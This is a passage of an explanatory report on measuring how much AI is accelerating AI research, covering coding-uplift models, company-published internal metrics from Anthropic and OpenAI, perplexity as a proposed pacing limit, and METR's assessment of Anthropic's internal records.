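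This limit applies only if researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When code becomes cheap, they may write more of it, for example to run an experiment that would once have taken too long to set up. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the benefit from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that coding used to take half of researchers' time and that AI didn't help with the rest. In the simplest economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, the value of research is then

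value = √(code × other work)

If researchers produce eight times as much code and their other work stays constant, they produce √8, or about 2.83, times as much value. Kwa uses "value" to mean serial uplift, so this is as useful as having everyone work 2.83 times faster at everything.

Surprisingly, Kwa's result hardly changes if code and other work are better or worse substitutes than this model assumes. If they are poor substitutes, researchers will move time from coding to other work as coding gets faster, so coding must have become about 23 times faster for total code to rise eightfold. Uplift is then 2.7x. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend more time coding, so a speed-up of about five times is enough to produce the same amount of code, and uplift is 2.9x. Kwa prefers the amount of code to estimates of coding speed because the amount already reflects how people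 chose to spend their time.

A strict bottleneck would be impossible in this model. If every unit of code needed a fixed amount of other work, researchers could at most double their code by putting all their time into that other work. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. This estimate is also hard to fit into the model, because Kwa's formula would then require coding to be about 270 times faster and to take up less than 2% of researchers' time. The two elasticities describe different stages of work, so they needn't match exactly, but a likelier reason for such a large mismatch is that the new code is worth less per line than the old.

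Kwa takes seriously the possibility that AI makes code longer-winded. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a factor of 1.8, near the middle of that range, lowers the estimated uplift to about 2x. People may also write code they barely need, or spend more time coding because AI has made it more fun. Kwa replies that Anthropic's code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times in mid-2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so he doubts that longer-winded code explains much of the rise. His central estimate of uplift is about 2.5x.

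Other METR staff disagreed. Nate Rush, who co-led the 2025 trial, thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of one metric. Rush argued that if AI writes 1.5 times as many lines as needed, and about half of what remains after removing the surplus is nearly worthless, Anthropic produced only about 2.5 times as much real code. In Kwa's simplest model, that gives an uplift of 1.6x, almost the same as Redwood Research's guess. Kwa and Rush thus disagree mainly about the value of a line of code, and Anthropic could help settle this by examining a sample of its old and new code.

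Even a correct figure for researchers' uplift would overstate the effect on AI progress, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Redwood Research estimates that the pace of research rises with labour speed to the power 0.55, if computing power stays the same. It also attributes only two thirds of AI progress to research on better algorithms, and the rest to larger training runs. Applying both adjustments to the figures above gives the following:

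| Serial uplift for researchers | Pace of algorithmic research | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 2.83x (Kwa's simplest model) | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| 4x (Anthropic's survey, taken literally) | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| 5.3x | 2.5x | 2.0x |

Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, a 4x uplift would speed up AI progress by 1.3x to 2.1x.

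Anthropic agrees that doubling each person's productivity would fall far short of doubling AI progress, but it estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. Combined with its survey, that implies an uplift of about 40x, compared with Redwood Research's 5.3x. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning, because a company that thinks doubling progress takes a 40x uplift will see little danger in 5x.

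### From uplift to a date

AI Futures Project uses coding uplift to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple version of this method with three inputs: the current uplift, the time it takes for the quantity "uplift minus one" to double, and the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives.

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a starting uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the Automated Coder in May 2028, 21 months after the group published the model in August 2026. The next table changes one input at a time.

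| Change | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 months |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months |
| Present uplift of 4x | 2.7 | 13 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months |
| Milestone at 32x | 5.0 | 25 months |

The uplift at the milestone is purely a judgement, but it affects the forecast less than the other inputs do. Raising it from 20x to the full model's 32x adds less than four months.

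There is far more evidence about present uplift, but it conflicts. Kokotajlo treats METR's 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, and he also weighs Anthropic's 4x and a private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. The choice between 1.2x and 4x moves the forecast by 20 months. The forecast is most sensitive to low values because the model uses uplift minus one. Reducing uplift from 1.2x to 1.04x therefore cuts the gain to a fifth and adds almost another year.

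The doubling time has the most influence, and it is the least well known of the measurable inputs. In Anthropic's surveys, the gain rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months. That is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend on Anthropic's capability index. In effect, they treated the seven months between the surveys as about a year. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to researchers who had the impression that uplift is growing more slowly.

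The group's argument that a constant bias leaves the trend intact holds only if staff always inflate the gain (uplift minus one) by the same factor. If they inflate the uplift itself by a constant factor, the doubling time changes. For example, if both survey figures were 20% too high, the true values would be 1.04x and 3.3x, and the gain would have doubled every 1.2 months instead of every two. The first survey measured such a small gain that even a small error in it can change the doubling time this much.

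METR's trials can't supply a doubling time, since the first one found a negative gain. The records of He and colleagues offer a rough outside check on Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months. They estimate that uplift rose from 1.51x three months after a developer adopted AI to 1.99x after nine months, so the gain nearly doubled in six months. That is close to Kokotajlo's figure, but it comes from one unusually favourable company, and part of the increase may come from practice, which can't keep doubling the gain.

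## What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies can also use their own records to measure how much research their models do, instead of asking staff how much faster they work. The records cover real work, including work by unreleased models, which outsiders can rarely observe in any other way. But the companies decide what to count and when to publish it, and they usually do the rating themselves.

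| Measure | What the company counts | Who or what rates it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI-written code | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Anthropic, from its code records | Almost nothing, since the code is private |
| Anthropic: R&D Automation Index | Share of research work at each level of automation | Anthropic's own models, from internal records | The scale, but not the records |
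| Anthropic: training-code task | How much faster a program runs after Claude has worked on it | A timer | Nothing without the original program |
| OpenAI: success on real tasks | Share of researchers' requests that agents complete | An AI classifier | The method, but not the sessions |
| OpenAI: perplexity | How well a model predicts a fixed body of code | An automatic calculation | The result, if OpenAI shares the code |

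### Anthropic's figures

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. This share is hard to use for forecasting because it will level off as it nears 100%, however capable the models become. It also doesn't show whether a programmer dictated every function in detail or typed a one-line request.

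Claude's share of Anthropic's code doesn't show that people write less code than before. Anthropic's code output per person is eight times its 2021–2024 level, so if Claude wrote exactly 80% of it, each person wrote 1.6 times as much as before on average. Human-written code per person has fallen only if Claude's share is above 87.5%. More code also means more to check, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

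In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic based the measure on Slack messages and other internal records. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

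The share of work at AL4 doubled at least 4.7 times in six months, but it can't double twice more without passing 100%. The cut-off between levels may exaggerate the speed of the change. Roughly two thirds of the work was at AL3 in August. If many of those tasks are just short of AL4, a slightly better model, or slightly more trust from staff, could move many of them up at once.

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Switching to a more generous rater partway through would also distort the trend. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises that evaluators from several outside organisations will monitor the figures from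 inside the company.

The training-code task has a more objective score. Claude has to make model-training code run faster, and its speed-up rose from 3x to 52x in under a year, according to the blog Gaugr. That is about four doublings, or at least one every three months. But the score depends on how inefficient the original program was, and the hardware limits how fast any program can run. The 52x result also doesn't mean Anthropic can speed up its real training runs by anything like that much, since its engineers have presumably already removed the obvious inefficiencies. A Redwood Research author saw far slower progress when he asked AI to improve something experts had already optimised.

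Anthropic has also tested research judgement by comparing the next step a model proposed in a research session with the one a person chose. gentic.news reports that the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. Both results depend heavily on who judges the steps and the open-ended work. A next step is also easier to judge than a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

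### OpenAI's data on real tasks

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had used its own metrics. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published the result. The definition is also loose, because it sets no success rate and no limit on how much direction the system may need. It covers well-defined tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

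The data OpenAI published with the announcement are more useful than the label. OpenAI used an AI classifier on researchers' sessions with coding agents to estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which would make the success rates too high if most of those sessions were failures. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

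In November, OpenAI reported how often agents finished tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Success varied widely between kinds of work. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, and a classifier could miss some of these. The lower rates matter most for forecasts of an Automated Coder because they cover the tasks that involve the most programming.

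Researchers' use of agents grew much faster than the agents' success rates. At list prices, the median researcher's daily AI use rose fourfold in about two months, from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, while the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks took seven months to double. Usage also rises when staff find new things to try or run more agents at once, so it is a poor guide to how much more a model can do.

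OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The headcount question closely resembles the definition of an Automated Coder. Someone who would give up 40% of a team to keep the agents believes that the remaining 60% with agents would be at least as productive as the full team without them, an uplift of about 1.7x or more.

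Faster research should eventually make the models improve faster. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17% faster, and the two indices may not be fully comparable. Much of the growth in agent use is too recent to have affected finished models, so a larger effect could still appear.

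Automation at OpenAI has also begun to extend to the ideas behind its models. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). One said his main idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

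### Naam's criticism of task-length forecasts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses OpenAI's task data to quantify his claim that METR's time-horizon chart is both too high and too steep as a guide to real research. He estimates that the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time is about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

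The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI. The remaining factor of about two in that gap comes from extrapolation, which uses newer models' ECI scores to predict horizons that METR hasn't measured.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The estimates in the table come from fitting the logistic curve from METR's method to the two rates for each month. The fit assumes task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.

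| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

This supports Naam's figure for OpenAI and his claim of slow growth at 80% success. But at 50% success, the same data show growth nearly as fast as METR's recent trend. The 80% estimates are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it. Google has published data for only one period, so the case for slow growth depends entirely on OpenAI's data.

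One reply to Naam is that the two sources measure different tasks. Lee points out that company work is messier than METR's self-contained tasks. The human times also differ, because METR doesn't time specialists in the particular task, and Naam accepts that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. At that upper limit, a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes would take METR's test-takers more than two and a half hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. The gap would then not show that METR's measurements were wrong, but anyone who used them to forecast research inside a company would still have to correct for the difference in expertise.

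The mix of tasks also changes over time. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If researchers assign equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 52%. If serving code later makes up three quarters of the tasks, the overall rate falls to about 39%, even though the agents are as good as before. OpenAI saw researchers delegate more high-level and longer tasks during 2026, which could hide progress. But it warns that changes in delegation may also explain part of the improvement, for example if researchers learned which tasks agents do well. OpenAI could separate these effects by recalculating every month's rate for a fixed mix of tasks.

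A third reply concerns the standard of success. An 80% threshold is very sensitive to requests that no agent could complete. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier for METR's curve, that makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter than it would be on the possible tasks alone. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he finds that uncertainty about its size doesn't change his main conclusions. The requirement to work unaided also matters. In OpenAI's September data, ignoring successes that involved human help would have cut the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks by more than half.

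Naam therefore makes a strong case about how much unaided work AI can do reliably today, but a weaker one about how fast that is changing, which matters far more for a forecast. A constant 33-fold gap would delay real work by five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. But if the 80% horizon starts at 16 minutes and doubles only every 18 months, it will take about 19 years to reach one working year, compared with a little over four years if it doubles every four months. Seven months of data from one company are not enough to tell which rate will hold.

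### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI published another internal series, the perplexity of its base models. A base model has finished pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, but hasn't yet had the later training that makes it a useful assistant. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model assigns a probability *p* to the one that actually comes next. Then

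log-perplexity = the average of −ln(*p*) over all tokens

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. A model that narrows every next token down to ten equally likely options has a perplexity of 10. A model that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0, so lower is better.

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table gives some of the published values and the typical probability (the geometric mean) each implies for the correct token.

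| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Perplexity doesn't saturate the way a benchmark does. A model gains nothing on a benchmark question it already gets right, but it can keep lowering its perplexity by giving the correct token a higher probability. OpenAI can therefore compare GPT-3.5 with its newest model on the same data. Perplexity can only fall so far, though, because code can continue in more than one reasonable way and no model can predict all of it with certainty.

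Nobody knows where that limit is, which makes the trend hard to interpret. If the lowest possible value is 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 closed almost half of the remaining gap. If it is 0.3, the same fall closed about a quarter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects perplexity to fall more slowly near the limit and each small gain to bring a larger increase in ability. If he is right, a slower fall in perplexity would not be evidence that AI progress is slowing.

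In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes using perplexity to pace AI development. He argues that new abilities emerge from pretraining and that developers can't predict which ones will appear. He wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A limit on computing power would be simpler, but better algorithms would let companies build stronger models without exceeding it. Perplexity reflects both better algorithms and more computing power. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki has set neither a first limit nor a date.

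Perplexity's biggest gap as a measure is that it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Reasoning at length before answering makes models far more capable but doesn't lower their perplexity. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the perplexity series shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet GPT-5, released before GPT-5.2, already scored 24 points above GPT-4 on the ECI. A forecaster who relied on perplexity would have missed most of the progress in those years.

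Companies could also get around a perplexity limit by putting more effort into later training. OpenAI's records show that when one class of models is restricted, work can easily shift to others. In the week after OpenAI imposed extra security rules on experiments with Astra in August, the computing power allocated to that class of models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

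The series shows a steep improvement in 2026. OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. The writer Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Zvi doubts but considers possible. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, which changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model will have an 11% higher average loss per token. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress.

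Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, but Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggests that companies with different tokenizers report loss per byte of text instead. They would still need shared test data, and a company that trains on more code would do better on OpenAI's test without necessarily having a better model overall.

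Forecasters also can't easily use perplexity to predict when an ability will arrive. OpenAI matched perplexity values to abilities only after seeing what the models could do, and Pachocki says he doesn't know which abilities the next range will bring. The mathematical results came at a perplexity of 0.76, but the models had improved in many other ways by then. Extrapolating the curve to 0.69 wouldn't tell a forecaster whether a model at that level would be an Automated Coder.

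### What companies choose to publish

Companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress. Apparent progress attracts investors, customers and staff, and OpenAI had publicly committed to having an automated intern by September. It published its November report on the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic published its 26% figure two months before its shares began trading, which Zvi dates to 19 November. Both companies also want governments or competitors to help control the pace of AI development, and evidence of rapid automation strengthens the case for doing so.

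Companies also have reasons to understate how much AI contributes to their research. Evidence that AI is building AI could bring stricter regulation or trigger restrictions in a company's own safety policy, and detailed figures can help competitors. A company may therefore not be candid even when it reports an unflattering result. OpenAI's low success rates on some coding tasks make its agents look weaker, but they also support its reassurance that people remain central to research. The perplexity series is more credible in this respect because OpenAI published it even though it gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

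Selective publication can bias a trend even if every published number is correct. Suppose a company tracks ten equally good measures of the same growth rate, which differ only through random error. If it publishes only the fastest-growing one, the reported rate will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. If it publishes only the slowest, the rate will on average be too low by the same amount. Outsiders can't correct for this without knowing what else the company tracked.

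Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its investigation, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that the public evidence is incomplete. Leaving out unreleased models can also change estimates of progress. Adding the latest ones raised the estimated acceleration in Anthropic's capability index from about 1.7x to 1.9x, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

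A company's silence is harder to interpret than a redaction. Anthropic hasn't published perplexity figures, and the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspects that METR saw them. But Zvi notes that Anthropic is in a legally restricted "quiet period" until 14 December because of its share listing, and could be sued over figures it left out of its prospectus. Its silence before then is therefore weak evidence about whether the figures are good or bad.

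A fixed publication schedule would give companies less room to report selectively, provided the definitions also stay fixed. OpenAI updated its method between September and November but published a longer series using the new method, so forecasters can compare March with October on the same basis. Anthropic plans to publish its automation index regularly. Whenever it changes the model that rates the work, it will need to publish earlier values using the new model too, or the switch could look like a change in the pace of automation.

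## METR's assessment inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal records, and it published its findings on 5 November. Outsiders can check a company's claims about its research far better with access to such records. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon stop progress from accelerating further.

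### The team and its access

The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, that comes to roughly half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI for free, which it did mostly to analyse the data.

Zvi quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic shared:

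- benchmark and AECI scores for internal models, with sample tasks
- the history of its algorithms' efficiency and of model strength in pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training computation in many areas
- headcount, and which staff Anthropic credited with which progress
- surveys of how much AI sped up each team
- lines of code, pull requests and spending on AI agents
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously

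METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide range of topics, excluding particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, analysed some of it and gave feedback. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. Their help also gave the company some influence over the evidence before any redactions.

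METR then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. METR instead published a table of the important items it could and could not discuss. The table is incomplete because METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

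### How METR estimated the acceleration

The main evidence that stayed public comes from the AECI, on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x). In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a LessWrong user who redrew METR's chart, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. These figures all depend on the index's somewhat arbitrary scale.

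Forecasters have reason to be careful with a bend in a line like this, because a similar method often produced false alarms in simulations by Ho and colleagues. The case for an acceleration is much stronger if other evidence also supports it.

METR's overall judgement draws on that other evidence, including what Anthropic redacted. Most METR staff on the project concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. This range is a little wider at both ends than the statistical interval, which makes sense because the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the AECI measures the right thing.

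The conclusion went against METR's expectations. Research tends to bring diminishing returns, and AI progress depends heavily on adding computing power, so METR had thought a large acceleration would need some other input to grow remarkably fast. Team members still disagreed somewhat among themselves after seeing the evidence.

### Unreleased models

The estimate rose as Anthropic finished more models. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5x or more, according to Zvi. METR later raised an estimate of 1.7x to 1.9x by adding unreleased models. The 1.7x came from the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express reports that the recent unreleased models are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

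Zvi thinks the unreleased models rule out the idea that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos models and otherwise kept to its old pace, which someone could argue from the public models alone. But there are only a few unreleased models, and they are all at the end of the trend line, where each point has the most influence on the slope.

The gap between internal and public models seems to come mostly from delayed release. On METR's chart, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and dprkay puts the differences at only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate. Dprkay thinks each pair consists of versions of the same pretrained model. A company that gains 29 points a year and holds back its best model for two months would be about five points ahead of public models.

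### Other ways to analyse the scores

METR's result also depends on how METR analyses the data. The table includes the alternative estimates that Bot Mutiny reports and converts each into the time needed to repeat two years of earlier progress.

| Analysis | Acceleration | Time for two years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternatives | 1.1x | 22 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x | 17 months |
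| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7x | 14 months |
| METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9x | 13 months |
| Highest of METR's alternatives | 2.9x | 8 months |

The extremes seem to be rare. The podcast host Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR tried different statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out certain models, and that almost every version came out at around twice the old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.)

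METR suggests two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. One is that Anthropic's rivals had better models in 2025, so part of Anthropic's later gain closed that gap rather than moving the whole industry forward. The other is that rivals had tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, so the comparison understates how good Anthropic's models are. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

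METR also concedes that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. If a normal pace were 20 points a year instead of 15, a gain of 29 points would be only a 1.45x acceleration. But 15 points a year is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the best models of all companies since 2024. The comparison is loose because the two indices use different tests, but it gives no sign that Anthropic's earlier pace was abnormally slow.

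Rodriguez considers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection the strongest she has seen. Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, he finds that the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Dprkay did a similar analysis without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump with no change in slope does not fit, but a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the pre-Mythos rate fits well.

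The choice between these readings matters most for predicting the following year. Suppose Anthropic gained 29 points in a year, after previously gaining 15 a year. If the trend accelerated only 1.4x, it explains about 21 of those points, and the jump explains the other eight. A forecaster who believes in the jump would predict 21 points for the next year, unless another much larger training run is due, while one who believes the trend itself became steeper would predict 29.

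The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had left unredacted, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. According to Rodriguez, METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. If so, Ord's objection weakens the public case without refuting METR's full case, and outsiders cannot test the most important part.

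### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Anthropic trains with more computing power than it used to, but METR is confident that this did not cause the acceleration. A company can multiply its computing power by the same factor every year and still improve at a constant rate on the AECI. Its computing power would have to grow enormously faster to double that rate.

Redwood Research estimates that larger training runs account for a third of AI progress. If better algorithms kept contributing at their old rate, the contribution from computing power would have to quadruple to double the overall rate of progress (⅔ + 4 × ⅓ = 2). A company whose training computation used to grow fourfold a year would need it to grow 256-fold a year (4⁴). METR had Anthropic's computing figures and would almost certainly have noticed growth that large. Ord could still be right about Mythos, since total computation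 can follow its old trend while individual models grow in large steps.

METR also considered causes other than AI. According to Rodriguez, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Most of the public evidence that AI caused the acceleration comes from Anthropic staff. One researcher said Anthropic had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although they saw early signs of AI contributing autonomously to several parts of the training process.

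The timing is also consistent with AI contributing to the speedup, since progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude had become able to write code on its own for hours. But METR believes that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, which makes the timing weaker evidence. It thinks AI's share of the speedup has grown since then.

METR guesses that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration is due to AI, but says this is very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning, so outsiders can only work out what the number implies. If progress runs at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would run at 1.2 times the old rate. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) read METR's estimate the same way in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, when they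 moved their forecasts earlier.

Both numbers are uncertain, and the uncertainties compound. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x gives an AI speed-up of 1.2x to 2.1x. If AI accounted for only half of a twofold acceleration, its speed-up would be 1.3x.

### The staff polls of October 2026

In informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR considers the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

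An average can also hide a wide spread. If nine people reported 5x and one reported 75x, the average would be 12x. As with Anthropic's earlier surveys, people may have been thinking of work they would never have done without AI.

Redwood Research's model shows how far the polls are from METR's estimate. If AI made all of Anthropic's research labour 12 times faster, AI progress would be almost three times as fast. A 1.7x speed-up in AI progress would need a labour uplift of only about 3.5x. The two are consistent in the model only if research gains very little from faster labour when computing power is fixed. If the exponent for that gain is 0.3, the lowest value Redwood Research considers somewhat plausible, a 12x uplift gives a speed-up of about 1.7x.

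METR's estimate is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier figures, which implied that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40x. Even the uplift reported in the October polls is far below 40x, so if AI has caused most of a doubling, Anthropic greatly overestimated the uplift needed.

As with the earlier surveys, the increase since Mythos 5 is more informative than the level only if the bias stayed constant, and forecasters can't be sure that it did when the answers were casual. They can use the polls as a sign that staff find the newer model much more useful, but not as a value for current uplift in a formula.

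### Bottlenecks

METR looked for anything that might halt progress over the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, data, and the computing power for training and experiments. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck and no strongly diminishing returns. It therefore sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further.

This is one of the least certain findings. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and METR says it is not confident in its current view. According to Zvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks, so outside specialists in chips or data can't check it for errors. The finding also covers only one year. A forecaster who extends the faster trend to 2029 has to assume that no bottleneck will appear after the period METR examined.

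### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safety measures to what its models can do, sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research.
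2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

Rodriguez says Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, and to have made its models much harder to steal, by the time it reaches this point.

In its public *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic maintained that it had not reached the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with what METR disclosed about the private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of 2.

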